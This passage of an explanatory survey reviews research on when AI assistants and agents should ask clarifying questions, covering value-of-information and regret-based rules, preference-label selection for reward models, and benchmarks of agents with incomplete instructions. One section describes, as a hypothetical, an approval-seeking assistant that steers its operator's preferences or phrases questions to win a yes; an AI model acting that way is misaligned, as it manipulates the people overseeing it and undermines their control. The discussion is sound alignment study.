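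*Act or Clarify?* similarly describes the clarifying questions people ask as a balance between caution and the pressure to act. *Value of Information* (2026) argues that rules based only on an agent's confidence often fail because they ignore the stakes. Information gain also ignored the stakes when it gave f3 and f4 equal scores.

According to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a system should hand over a decision when its own expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus the loss from asking. High uncertainty alone isn't a sufficient reason. By this rule, the system shouldn't hand over the decision about the garbled file f6, because the researcher would only be guessing too.

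*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to assistants built on language models. Its method, REVOIR, has a model list possible intentions behind a request and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. To evaluate a question, it draws an intention from the list, predicts how a user with that intention would answer, and scores the best response it could give after that answer. It asks the question only if this score, minus a penalty for making the user read and answer it, exceeds the value of responding now.

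On ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR was about as accurate as two methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty about the user's intention, but with one of the language models tested, those methods asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied about half the preferences without seeing examples of other users. It nearly matched a system that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

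Simulated users answered the questions in both tests, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe testing with real users as an important next step. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. When the penalty is 30, a method like this would assign zero value to a first question about f3, so it would never reach the second question that makes asking worthwhile.

### Planning for the worst reading

Expected loss depends on how likely each reading is, and the assistant may have little basis for saying. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use a rule that doesn't need these probabilities. The regret of an action under one reading is how much worse it does than the best action under that same reading. The assistant finds each action's largest regret over all the readings and chooses the action for which this is smallest:

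MR(*a*) = maxₕ [ maxₐ′ *U*(*a*′, *h*) − *U*(*a*, *h*) ]

Here *U*(*a*, *h*) is the value of action *a* if *h* is the intended reading. Deleting f3 has a maximum regret of 20 and keeping it has a maximum regret of 1, so this rule, called *minimax regret*, favours keeping the file. It would still do so if D had only a 1% chance of being right, although deleting the file would then have an expected loss of 0.2 points, against 0.99 for keeping it.

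Minimax regret is less cautious than *maximin*, which chooses the action with the best worst case. Suppose one plan scores −10 under one goal and 50 under another, while a second plan scores −9 and 0. Maximin chooses the second plan because its worst score is −9 rather than −10. Minimax regret chooses the first because it scores at most 1 point less than the other plan under either goal, while the second could score 50 points less.

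Regan and Boutilier use regret to choose questions too. Their system keeps an upper and a lower limit for the reward of each action in each state, and asks whether the true reward is above the midpoint. Either answer halves the range. The system can ask next about the widest range, or it can also take into account how often a reward would matter, either to the current plan or to the plan that would beat it by the most in the worst case.

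They compared these on 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. The second method found a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 questions on average, although 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. Always asking about the widest range left only 15.6% of the uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly. Most of the uncertainty about the rewards didn't affect which plan was best, so the system had no reason to ask about it.

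The same happened when the task was to share computing resources between two servers. Simulated users answered questions about only 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action under the regret-based method, compared with 68% under a maximin version. However, these users never made mistakes, and Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers for later work. Computing the exact regret was also feasible only for small problems.

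### Asking which side effects are allowed

A person may give a robot a clear goal but say little about what it can disturb while pursuing it. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the robot's surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it has no instructions about. The robot treats the last group as forbidden until the user gives permission.

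In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet, and others require it to open a door, move a box or both. Here is a simplified version with invented distances:

| Route | Steps | Permission needed |
|---|---|---|
| Over the carpet | 5 | Dirty the carpet |
| Past the box | 7 | Move the box and open the door |
| Around the box | 10 | Open the door |
| Long detour | 20 | None |

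Without permission, the robot has to take the detour. If it can ask about only one feature, the regret of a question is the most the robot could lose by asking it instead of another. Asking about the carpet is worst if the owner forbids dirtying it but would have allowed opening the door. The robot walks 20 steps instead of 10, so the regret is 10. Asking about the door has a regret of 15, because the owner might forbid opening it but not mind about the carpet. Asking about the box also has a regret of 15, since moving it doesn't help unless the robot can also open the door. The robot should therefore ask about the carpet.

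This is a poor choice if the robot has some idea of what the owner would allow. Suppose there is a 10% chance she would allow a dirty carpet and a 90% chance she would let the robot open the door. Asking about the carpet then saves 1.5 steps on average, and asking about the door saves 9.

The full example has another door and another box that the robot's best route would leave alone whatever the user said about the other features. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm identifies such features and never asks about them. In the worst case, its computation doubles with each additional relevant feature. Designers can use approximations without making the robot less safe, because a worse choice of question may lengthen the robot's route, but the robot still changes only what the user has allowed.

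That safety again depends on a complete list of features, and also on what the user thinks she is permitting. Zhang and colleagues mention that an open door can let the cat out. A user who allows the robot to open a door may assume that the robot will close it again, so they also consider asking her whether the robot has to close the door.

Sometimes no route is safe without permission. In a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang and colleagues try to minimize the expected number of questions needed to either find a safe plan or prove that none exists, in which case the robot shouldn't do the task.

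### Letting a mentor decide

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that plans for the worst but ignores the least likely possibilities. It considers many models of the world, each predicting what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive. At each step, it does the following:

1. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold *β*, such as 95%.
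2. It finds the plan that does best under the least favourable of these models. Call the plan's value in that case *Y*.
3. It picks one world-model and one model of its mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates the value *X* of letting the mentor act.
4. If *X* exceeds *Y* by more than a random positive amount, or if *Y* is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise, the agent follows its plan.

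Suppose the agent has two models. In the first, which has a probability of 97%, deleting a cited log is harmless. In the second, which has a probability of 3%, deleting one ends all future reward. If *β* is 95%, the first model alone is enough to reach it, and the agent ignores the second. If *β* is 98%, the agent considers both, so any plan that deletes a cited log has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or, if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, lets the mentor decide.

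As long as nobody deletes a cited log, both models make the same predictions, so experience never makes the second less likely relative to the first. Cohen and Hutter use this to prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. The designers don't have to describe the event, but the agent's models must be rich enough to detect it. If *w* is the initial probability of the model in which the event ends all reward, then

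*P*(the agent never causes the event first) ≥ 1 − (1 − *β*)/*w*

If *w* is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a *β* of 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while at first, which would raise the probability of the true model and, with it, *w*.

They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking approaches zero, but they give no limit on how long this takes. The true world must be among the agent's models, and the calculation is intractable unless the set of models is very simple. Plaut and colleagues avoid calculating probabilities over world-models by assuming that a mentor's answers carry over to similar situations.

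In Cohen and Hutter's design, the mentor chooses the action instead of approving the agent's plan. They point out that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous plan even if she would never follow it herself. A researcher who would never delete a cited log might still approve a list of 500 files that includes one.

### Asking first, midway or afterwards

The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that spends 30 steps building a quarterly report for calendar quarters when the user meant fiscal quarters. They reason that if a share *C* of the work so far depends on the missing information, a late answer can keep at most 1 − *C* of its original value.

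To test this, they removed information from tasks and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of steps an agent needed with full instructions. Their more than 6,000 runs covered 84 incomplete tasks and four language models. These are the results on a set of tool-use tasks, where each score is the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing data source |
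|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Information about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through a task. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about data sources stays useful until about halfway, but by then the gain over never receiving it was only three points, and some groups of tasks were very small. They also say that any answer arriving after the midpoint is worse than none. But in their own code-repair tasks, success was 0.68 even when a missing rule arrived at 90%, compared with 0.56 without it.

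The agents in this experiment received the information without having to ask or interrupt anyone. An early question interrupts someone, and does so unnecessarily if the agent could have found the answer by looking. If a report in the next folder lists the logs an assistant needs, the assistant should read it before asking the researcher.

If the researcher is away, the assistant can delete the files that should be deleted under every reading and leave the rest until she returns. This works because the files are independent of one another and she can still delete the others later. It wouldn't work for the quarterly report, because each new table depends on what "quarter" means.

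The assistant can also state an assumption: "I've kept 100 logs that reports cite. Tell me if you want them deleted." The researcher has to reply only if the assumption is wrong, and if she never reads the message, the logs are still there. If the assistant instead deletes the logs permanently and tells her the next day, she can't get them back even if the assumption was wrong.

A trash folder makes it safer to act first. Suppose that noticing and reversing a wrong deletion counts as a loss of 2 points. If the researcher always notices, moving f3 to the trash has an expected loss of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which is less than 0.75 for keeping it or 1 for asking. But if she misses one mistake in ten before the folder empties, and so loses the full 20 points, the expected loss rises to 0.95 and the assistant should keep the file.

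Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include users' corrections in the value of acting. In a comparison using a small language model, methods were tested both with the first answer final and with users able to correct it. Only REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct its answers. But the simulated user knew the true intention and was always present to object to a wrong answer. A real user may miss a mistake, for example because a researcher doesn't remember which files used to be in a folder.

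### If the system can predict the answer

Paul Christiano objected that a capable system could predict what people would say, so the harder part is making it care. The calculation for f3 partly supports him, because it implies that a system that predicts people well should ask them fewer questions. If the assistant knows the researcher well enough to be 99% sure that she wants the file deleted, deleting it has an expected loss of 0.2 points. Asking loses 1 point, so the assistant should delete the file without asking.

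This works only if the assistant's confidence is justified. If it is right only 90% of the time when it is 99% sure, deleting the file has a true expected loss of 2 points. Keeping the file would have been better, with an expected loss of 0.9, but the assistant can't discover this from its own calculation. Someone has to compare its predictions with real answers, including answers to questions it considered unnecessary.

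A system may also lack the data to predict some answers. Arbital describes inductive ambiguities as cases where the data needed to settle the question automatically are missing. With a good model of people in general, a system may be able to predict that they care more about brains than about breezes, as Soares suggests, but it may not be able to predict whether a particular researcher still needs a certain log.

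Christiano's argument about motivation is stronger. If the assistant's real goal is to free as much disk space as possible, it may predict perfectly that the researcher would say "keep", but her answer wouldn't change which action best serves that goal. It would therefore calculate that asking her is worth nothing. An answer has value in these formulas only if the system already scores its actions by what she means.

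He proposes building systems that respect people's preferences about how those systems compute, including when they ask for clarification. The researcher might want the assistant to check with her before deleting any cited log, even if it is nearly certain of her answer. If deleting without permission itself loses 5 points, the expected loss from deleting f3 without asking rises to 5.2, so the assistant should ask or leave the file alone.

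But designers would have to teach the system this motivation too, and their examples could again fit more than one goal. "Do what the user wants" and "get the user to approve" lead to the same behavior whenever the user understands the question and nothing sways her answer. Soares warns that a system that models its operators may find it useful to change their preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. Designers can't simply forbid the system to influence its operators, because every question influences them to some extent. An assistant that only wanted approval could ask, "Shall I clear out the remaining clutter?", and the researcher might well say yes.

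## Does asking where reward models disagree save human labels?

Nobody can write a formula that scores every response to every prompt, so developers of language models train a reward model on people's choices. A person reads a prompt, such as "delete the old experiment logs", and two responses to it, then picks the response she prefers. Her choice is called a *preference label*. The reward model gives each response a score, and training adjusts the scores so that the Bradley-Terry model predicts people's choices from them as well as possible. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

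Data sets for training reward models often contain 60,000 human comparisons or more. The simplest way to collect them is to pick prompts and responses at random, but many of the resulting labels improve the reward model very little. A system could instead select which two responses to show people, or which prompts need a human label at all.

An ensemble of reward models can guide both choices by finding points where the models disagree. For example, half the models may predict that the researcher would prefer a response that deletes f3, the log that a report cites, while the other half predict that she would prefer one that keeps it.

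### Early results

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, training agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. People compared clips one or two seconds long. The system drew many possible pairs of clips, had each reward model in an ensemble predict the person's choice, and asked people about the pairs for which the predictions varied most.

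They called this a crude approximation. They compared it with choosing pairs at random, using a program with access to the true score to supply the labels. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement made the agents worse.

Gleave and Irving (2022) had no more success with text in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. Choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random, and disagreement was only weakly related to the ensemble's errors. They suspected that the models in the ensemble were too similar because all had started from the same language model. Ordinary ensembles had the same problem with the photographs of water birds.

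### Choosing which two responses to compare

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a far better result. Their method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match standard RLHF with 200,000.

The method uses an *epistemic neural network*, which takes an index number as an extra input and gives a different plausible prediction for each index. A language model with nine billion weights processes the prompt and the response, and a small network on top turns the result into a best estimate of the score. The system makes each of 100 alternative scores by adding to that estimate the outputs of two more small networks, one that keeps its random starting weights and one that learns from the labels. The alternatives differ most where the second network hasn't yet learned to compensate for the random one. The extra networks increase the size of the model by less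 than 5%.

For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, which make 120 pairs. Each of the 100 alternatives predicts the labeller's choice for each pair, and the system asks about the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

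Only part of the tenfold saving comes from this choice. In standard RLHF, the starting language model writes all the responses, and training begins after all the labels have been collected. Asghari and colleagues update the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels, so later labels apply to the better responses the model has learned to write. They also add a small positive constant to the training signal, which prevents the collapse in performance they saw in earlier methods of this kind. A version with both changes, but with pairs chosen at random from the 16 responses, also did much better than standard RLHF. Using uncertainty estimates to choose the pairs improved on that version, but by much less than tenfold.

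They also project that a million labels with their method would train a model as well as a billion with standard RLHF. They get this figure by fitting a curve to the standard RLHF results and extending it to 5,000 times as many labels as they had.

A reward model trained on real human choices and based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, supplied the labels. The same reward model also judged the final responses, so the results show how quickly the system learned to write responses that this particular model rated highly.

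### Uncertain pairs and lopsided pairs

A pair of responses whose label would improve the reward model a lot may not be a good pair for training the language model. Suppose a reward model scores two responses 2 and −1, each give or take 0.5. The gap between them is between 2 and 4, so the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring one is between 88% and 98%. If two other responses score 0.5 and 0.3, each give or take 1, the gap is between −1.8 and 2.2, and the probability is between 14% and 90%. A rule that selects for uncertainty would pick the second pair, while one that selects for the largest plausible gap would pick the first.

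Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared rules of both kinds in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, 30 language models each wrote a response, and each rule picked two. Another language model judged them by rating their truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions. The researchers used the resulting labels to train a reward model and, separately, to train a language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a reward model. Here are the gains over the untrained starting model, on scales from 0 to 1.

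| Rule | Responses it picks | Gain, language model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain preference | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | Two that are each plausibly the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A safe favourite and its strongest challenger | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | One plausibly the best, one plausibly the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
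| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | One from a large model, one from a small model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB, three methods from earlier work on active learning, all produced worse language models than random choice did. DTS and MaxMinLCB also produced worse reward models. InfoMax's reward model was 0.019 better than random choice's, but Melikidze and colleagues don't consider differences below 0.02 significant on this test.

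The paper's own two rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, did well at both tasks. The language model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules than with 60,000 chosen at random. The reduction in data was smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full original data set.

Melikidze and colleagues explain that DTS and MaxMinLCB tend to pick two strong responses, and the difference between them is too small to learn much from. A good response next to a bad one gives a clearer signal. This raises doubt about how much of the gain comes from learning what people want. DeltaQwen assumes that the larger model's response is better, without using an ensemble or a judge, and it had the highest gain for the language model. But its reward model was much worse than the one trained on random pairs, perhaps because all its comparisons came from the same two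 models.

The ranking also depends on the training method. When Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two alternatives, DRTS and DeltaUCB stayed near the top, but random choice also did remarkably well with large data sets. DeltaQwen did much worse.

### The case for asking about close pairs

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, want a reward model that predicts the winner of every comparison. For this purpose, it is a waste to ask about a pair whose winner is already clear, even if the size of the gap is very uncertain. Their rule scores each pair by

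uncertainty about the gap − size of the estimated gap

and asks about the pair with the highest score. In the example above, the gap for the first pair is 3, give or take 1, which gives a score of −2. The gap for the second is 0.2, give or take 2, which gives a score of 1.8. The first pair needs no more labels, because its winner is the same anywhere in the range.

The saving can be large in theory. Suppose there are 100 unrelated comparisons, and one has a gap a tenth as large as the others. A rule that always asks about the comparison with the widest range spreads its labels almost evenly and needs roughly 10,000 of them. Zhao and Jun's rule stops asking about each easy comparison once it is settled, and needs roughly 200. Both figures ignore constant and logarithmic factors.

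They tested the rule on a public data set from the AI company Anthropic, which contains people's choices between responses. They hid the labels and revealed them 50 at a time for the pairs each rule selected. The learner was a single layer on top of a fixed language model. Averaged over 50 runs, the learner predicted unseen choices more accurately with the new rule than with random selection or four other active rules.

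The reward models trained this way also picked better responses from sets of eight, as scored by two larger reward models. But the advantage over some rules was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

One of the rival rules always chose the pair with the smallest estimated gap for labeling. On the Anthropic data, it started slowly and then nearly caught up. It did much worse than every other method in a test on artificial data, which had 60 easy comparisons and 40 hard ones that all depended on much the same feature. The rule used most of its labels on the hard comparisons, so the system learned little about anything else. A small gap is therefore a poor reason to request a label unless the system also accounts for how much it still has to learn.

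### Leaving the agreed prompts to the ensemble

If the reward models already agree on a comparison, the system could use their prediction as the label and save the person's time for other prompts. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, do this with an ensemble of 20 small networks, or heads, on top of one shared model. For each batch of 128 prompts, the system does the following:

1. **Write responses.** The language model writes 20 responses to each prompt.
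2. **Vote.** Each head votes for the response it scores highest, and the system calculates the vote entropy for each prompt.
3. **Set a threshold.** The system splits the prompts into a high-entropy group and a low-entropy group, choosing the split that best separates the two. The threshold therefore changes from batch to batch.
4. **Ask about the disputed prompts.** For each prompt in the high group, one head picked at random chooses its favourite response. The system pairs this with the response for which the heads disagree most about the gap, and sends the pair to the labeller.
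5. **Label the rest.** For each prompt in the low group, the system takes the pair it is most confident about and uses the ensemble's average prediction as the label.
6. **Train.** The language model learns from both kinds of label. The ensemble learns only from the labeller's, so that it doesn't reinforce its own mistakes.

In steps 4 and 5, a filter removes pairs that the heads score as close. The system also sends every prompt to the labeller for the first eight batches, because the untrained heads would disagree at random.

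Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with ordinary online DPO, which sends every pair to the labeller, and with SEA, the most similar earlier method. SEA also uses an ensemble to choose pairs and to supply some of the labels, but it doesn't use disagreement to decide which prompts to send to the labeller. The scores below are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's responses, judged by GPT-4 Turbo and corrected for length.

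| Language model | AERO: labels | AERO: score | SEA: labels | SEA: score | Online DPO: labels | Online DPO: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 27,300 | 11.7% | 45,300 | 11.5% | 64,000 | 8.8% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 31,500 | 15.3% | 45,300 | 14.2% | 64,000 | 12.9% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 18,300 | 44.4% | 27,300 | 44.4% | 38,400 | 40.5% |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA and about half as many as online DPO, with scores at least as high. The models were small, and the largest had only one training run. On another test, with scores corrected for style, the largest model scored 17.0% before AERO training and 17.2% after, so any improvement was too small to detect.

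The best evidence that disagreement helps comes from a control experiment in which Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the labeller but picked them at random. In three runs with the smallest model, AERO had a higher average win rate than the random control at every number of labels they compared.

Another of their tests suggests that the adaptive threshold sends too many prompts to the labeller. When they sent only the most disputed 15%, the model reached a win rate of 66.2% against its starting version, with 10,400 labels. The adaptive threshold gave about 64% with about 27,000 labels, and sending 65% of the prompts gave 66.8% with 39,800. Each fixed share was run only once, so the differences in win rate may be noise, but the extra labels clearly didn't help much. The threshold depends only on how the scores in a batch are spread out, not on what a label costs or how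 much it would improve the model.

The ensemble's labels were often wrong. Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 of them against the labeller's and found that only 76.4% matched, even though the heads mostly agreed on these prompts and the system had picked the pair it was most confident about. If no training comparison had involved a cited log, the heads might all score the response that deletes f3 higher. AERO would then ask no one and train the language model to delete cited logs.

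### Whether to discard close pairs

AERO's filter may be compatible with Zhao and Jun's call to label pairs that could go either way, because an average prediction of 50–50 can reflect either a real dispute between heads or a toss-up, as with the wild cat and the blurred photograph. Half the heads may give a 90% chance that the researcher prefers the response that keeps the cited log, while the other half give a 10% chance. Or every head may give 50% because the two responses differ only in ending with "Done" or "All done".

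The filter distinguishes these pairs because it calculates the entropy of each head's prediction before averaging. With natural logarithms, the average is 0.33 for the cited log and 0.69 for "Done". AERO drops pairs above 0.6, roughly those where the typical head predicts between 29% and 71%. It therefore keeps the pair about the cited log, which Zhao and Jun's rule would also select for labeling.

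The methods do conflict over other pairs. Suppose the estimated gap between two responses is 0.2, give or take 0.5. The heads' predictions range from 43% to 67%, so AERO drops the pair, although it is still unclear which response people prefer. Zhao and Jun's rule gives the pair a score of 0.3 and sends it for human labeling after the more doubtful pairs.

Settling such a pair can take many labels. If 52% of people prefer one response, the coin-tossing formula gives 4,612 as the number of labels needed to be 95% sure which response the majority prefers. If 75% prefer it, 30 labels are enough. A reward model needs fewer because it also learns from similar pairs. But Zhao and Jun still have to assume that no pair is exactly tied, because their method would never settle a tied pair.

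Misranking two nearly equal responses usually does little harm when training a language model, so the filter makes sense there. The filter is riskier when people are divided. If half the people in a laboratory badly want to keep cited logs and the other half badly want the disk space, the heads may all learn to predict 50%. AERO would then discard the pair as a tie.

Removing the filter made only a small difference in Singhal and colleagues' experiments. But their labeller was a reward model that always chose the response it scored higher, however small the gap. People's answers about close pairs would be much noisier, so the filter might matter more with human labellers.

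Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, also separate close pairs from unfamiliar ones, but with one model instead of an ensemble. The model estimates how far a comparison is from its training data, and they send the unfamiliar ones to a slower language model that reasons before it answers. They don't send close pairs, because a better judge may not be able to settle those either. Sending the unfamiliar comparisons was more accurate than sending the same number at random.

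The result depends on having a judge that is more accurate than the reward model. On a difficult test where the style of a response can mislead, a leading reward model was right 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time.

### Disagreement that means nothing

Reward models can also disagree about scores without disagreeing about any choice. Suppose three heads give a pair of responses the scores 5 and 4, 2 and 1, and −1 and −2. The scores vary widely, but every head scores the first response 1 point higher, so each predicts that a person will choose it 73% of the time. Xu and colleagues point out that comparisons can't prevent this, because adding the same number to every score for a prompt doesn't change any predicted choice.

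A rule like InfoMax, which combines the uncertainties of the two separate scores, would put the probability for this pair anywhere from under 1% to over 99%. It might therefore choose a pair for labeling even though the heads completely agree about it. Asghari and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring how much the predicted choices vary. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, recommends a training penalty that keeps scores close to zero and notes that developers often overlook it.

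That comparison covered four kinds of estimate, including ensembles, and none was best in every case. The results depended less on the kind of estimate than on the size of the underlying language model and whether it had already learned to score responses. *RewardUQ* doesn't measure how many labels the better estimates would save, but it suggests why one study can find a large saving and another none. The same selection rule may work with one starting model and fail with another that gives it a poor measure of disagreement.

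### People and simulated labellers

All the 2025 and 2026 experiments on choosing comparisons or prompts used labels from another model, except those on the Anthropic data, which contain recorded human choices. Model labels cost little, so saving them is useful only as a test of methods that could save human labels. In three runs with the smallest language model, AERO used about 110,000 fewer labels than online DPO, but it generated ten times as many responses and needed about 160 hours of processor time instead of 67. If a person takes a minute over each comparison, 110,000 labels would take more than 1,800 hours, so the extra computing would be well worth it.

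A simulated labeller also doesn't get tired, skim long responses or misunderstand technical ones. The one Asghari and colleagues used does make mistakes on close pairs, because it picks each answer at random with probabilities set by its scores. But these mistakes follow exactly the formula the learner assumes.

People may find the selected pairs harder to judge than random ones. Suppose a person gets one in ten random comparisons wrong, but three in ten of the pairs selected because the reward models disagree. Each answer about a selected pair then provides at most 0.12 bits of information, compared with 0.53 if the error rate had stayed at one in ten. The system would need more than four times as many answers to learn the same amount, so a tenfold saving in labels measured with equally reliable answers would shrink to about twofold.

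## Clarifying questions in language-model assistants and agents

Preference labels shape an assistant before anyone uses it. When the researcher types "delete the old experiment logs", the assistant can still ask her what she means, and a language model can write the question itself. It has to detect that the request has several readings and then ask about them instead of picking one.

### Noticing ambiguity without asking about it

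Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested the two abilities separately. They took 1,000 factual questions from a public data set, 575 of them ambiguous. For instance, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the film versions of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Ten models answered the questions and then judged whether each one was ambiguous.

When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models recognised roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when answering, even the models with the highest rate of clarifying questions asked one only about 5% of the time. When given relevant Wikipedia passages, the models answered more accurately and asked even less often. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards responses people rate as helpful, which are usually answers rather than questions.

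The models may be worse at recognizing ambiguity than the title suggests. Without the passages, several of them also labeled more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. A model that labeled 70% of ambiguous questions and 60% of clear ones as ambiguous would barely distinguish the two, and an assistant that acted on those labels would mostly annoy people. The models also attributed ambiguity to names shared by several people or things more often than people did, and to unclear scope, such as whether "logs" means one folder or the whole disk, less often.

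These were older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answering short questions. An agent that works for an hour on a wrong guess wastes much more time. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on long tasks with information removed. They started with tasks that agents could mostly handle with full instructions, had a language model delete one or two pieces of each instruction, and ran agents on the result to see whether the loss mattered. They discarded deletions that left a different but complete task, such as removing the ages from "Find all users aged 18 to 34", which leaves a request for all users.

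This produced 285 incomplete tasks. The agents could call a tool named ask_user, in which another language model played the user. That model had the original instructions and answered only questions about the missing pieces. Here are the results for 100 tasks that required many software tools, counting a task as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Full instructions | Information missing, no asking | Information missing, asking allowed | Runs in which it asked | Points gained per question |
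|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

The last column shows the gain in success divided by the total number of questions. Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions in 300 runs and gained 32 points, or 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points but asked more than twice as many questions.

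Results fall from the first column to the second partly because of how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that three leading models had solved, and in half of the incomplete versions they knew that the missing piece was essential. The incomplete recovery is more informative, because the simulated user could supply everything that was missing and Opus 4.5 still failed 22 of the 100 tasks.

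How often a model asked also depended on the task. On code repair, Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs and did not improve by asking, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and improved from 69% to 91%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In a separate test with that model, Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could hurt the agent's performance more than deleting it. They suggest that an agent notices a missing detail more easily and is more likely to guess confidently when given a vague phrase.

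Many of the questions were also badly phrased. A language model reviewed them, and the most common fault it flagged was combining several questions into one. It flagged GPT-5.2 for asking too much in 38% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked anything.

### Rules that nobody mentioned

Pu and colleagues mostly studied missing information, while the log instruction is ambiguous. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared missing information with ambiguity. They adapted 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio, and wrote seven versions of each. One was complete, and in the other six the goal, context or constraints were either ambiguous or missing.

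The study ran every version three times with each pairing of five models and four harnesses. A *harness* is the software that assembles what the model sees and carries out its actions. The models were GLM-5.3 and two variants each of DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.6. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and followed every rule in the complete version, including any missing from the version it was given.

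No user ever replied in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated what replies would have been worth. Let *C* be 1 if the agent asked a question during a run and 0 if it didn't, let *J* be 1 if the run succeeded, and let *F* be the success rate of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. The estimated result is

*J*′ = (1 − *C*) *J* + *C F*

so a run with a question counts as if the agent had received full instructions.

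| What was wrong with the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Succeeded | Estimated success with replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
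| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent that isn't told the goal often can't continue, and answers to its questions would nearly triple its success rate. An agent that isn't told about a constraint finishes its work as often as one with full instructions, but it breaks the constraint in about 95% of runs and seldom asks first. As with the cited log, the instruction looks complete without the constraint, so nothing prompts the agent to ask.

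The zero in the last row is partly a result of the task design, because the tasks include tools that do exactly what the unstated rule forbids, and an agent can avoid them only by luck or unusual caution. When the rule was stated, the agents nearly always obeyed it. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state at the start which actions and data are permitted, which works better for unstated rules like this one than waiting for the agent to ask.

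Their estimates for the other rows are probably too high. They assume that a reply restores all the missing information and that the agent then works as well as if it had known everything from the start. Most agents in LHAW got replies and still fell short of that.

How often agents asked clarifying questions depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents using the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three harnesses. A developer can therefore change how often an assistant asks without changing the model.

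### Reports that answer a different question

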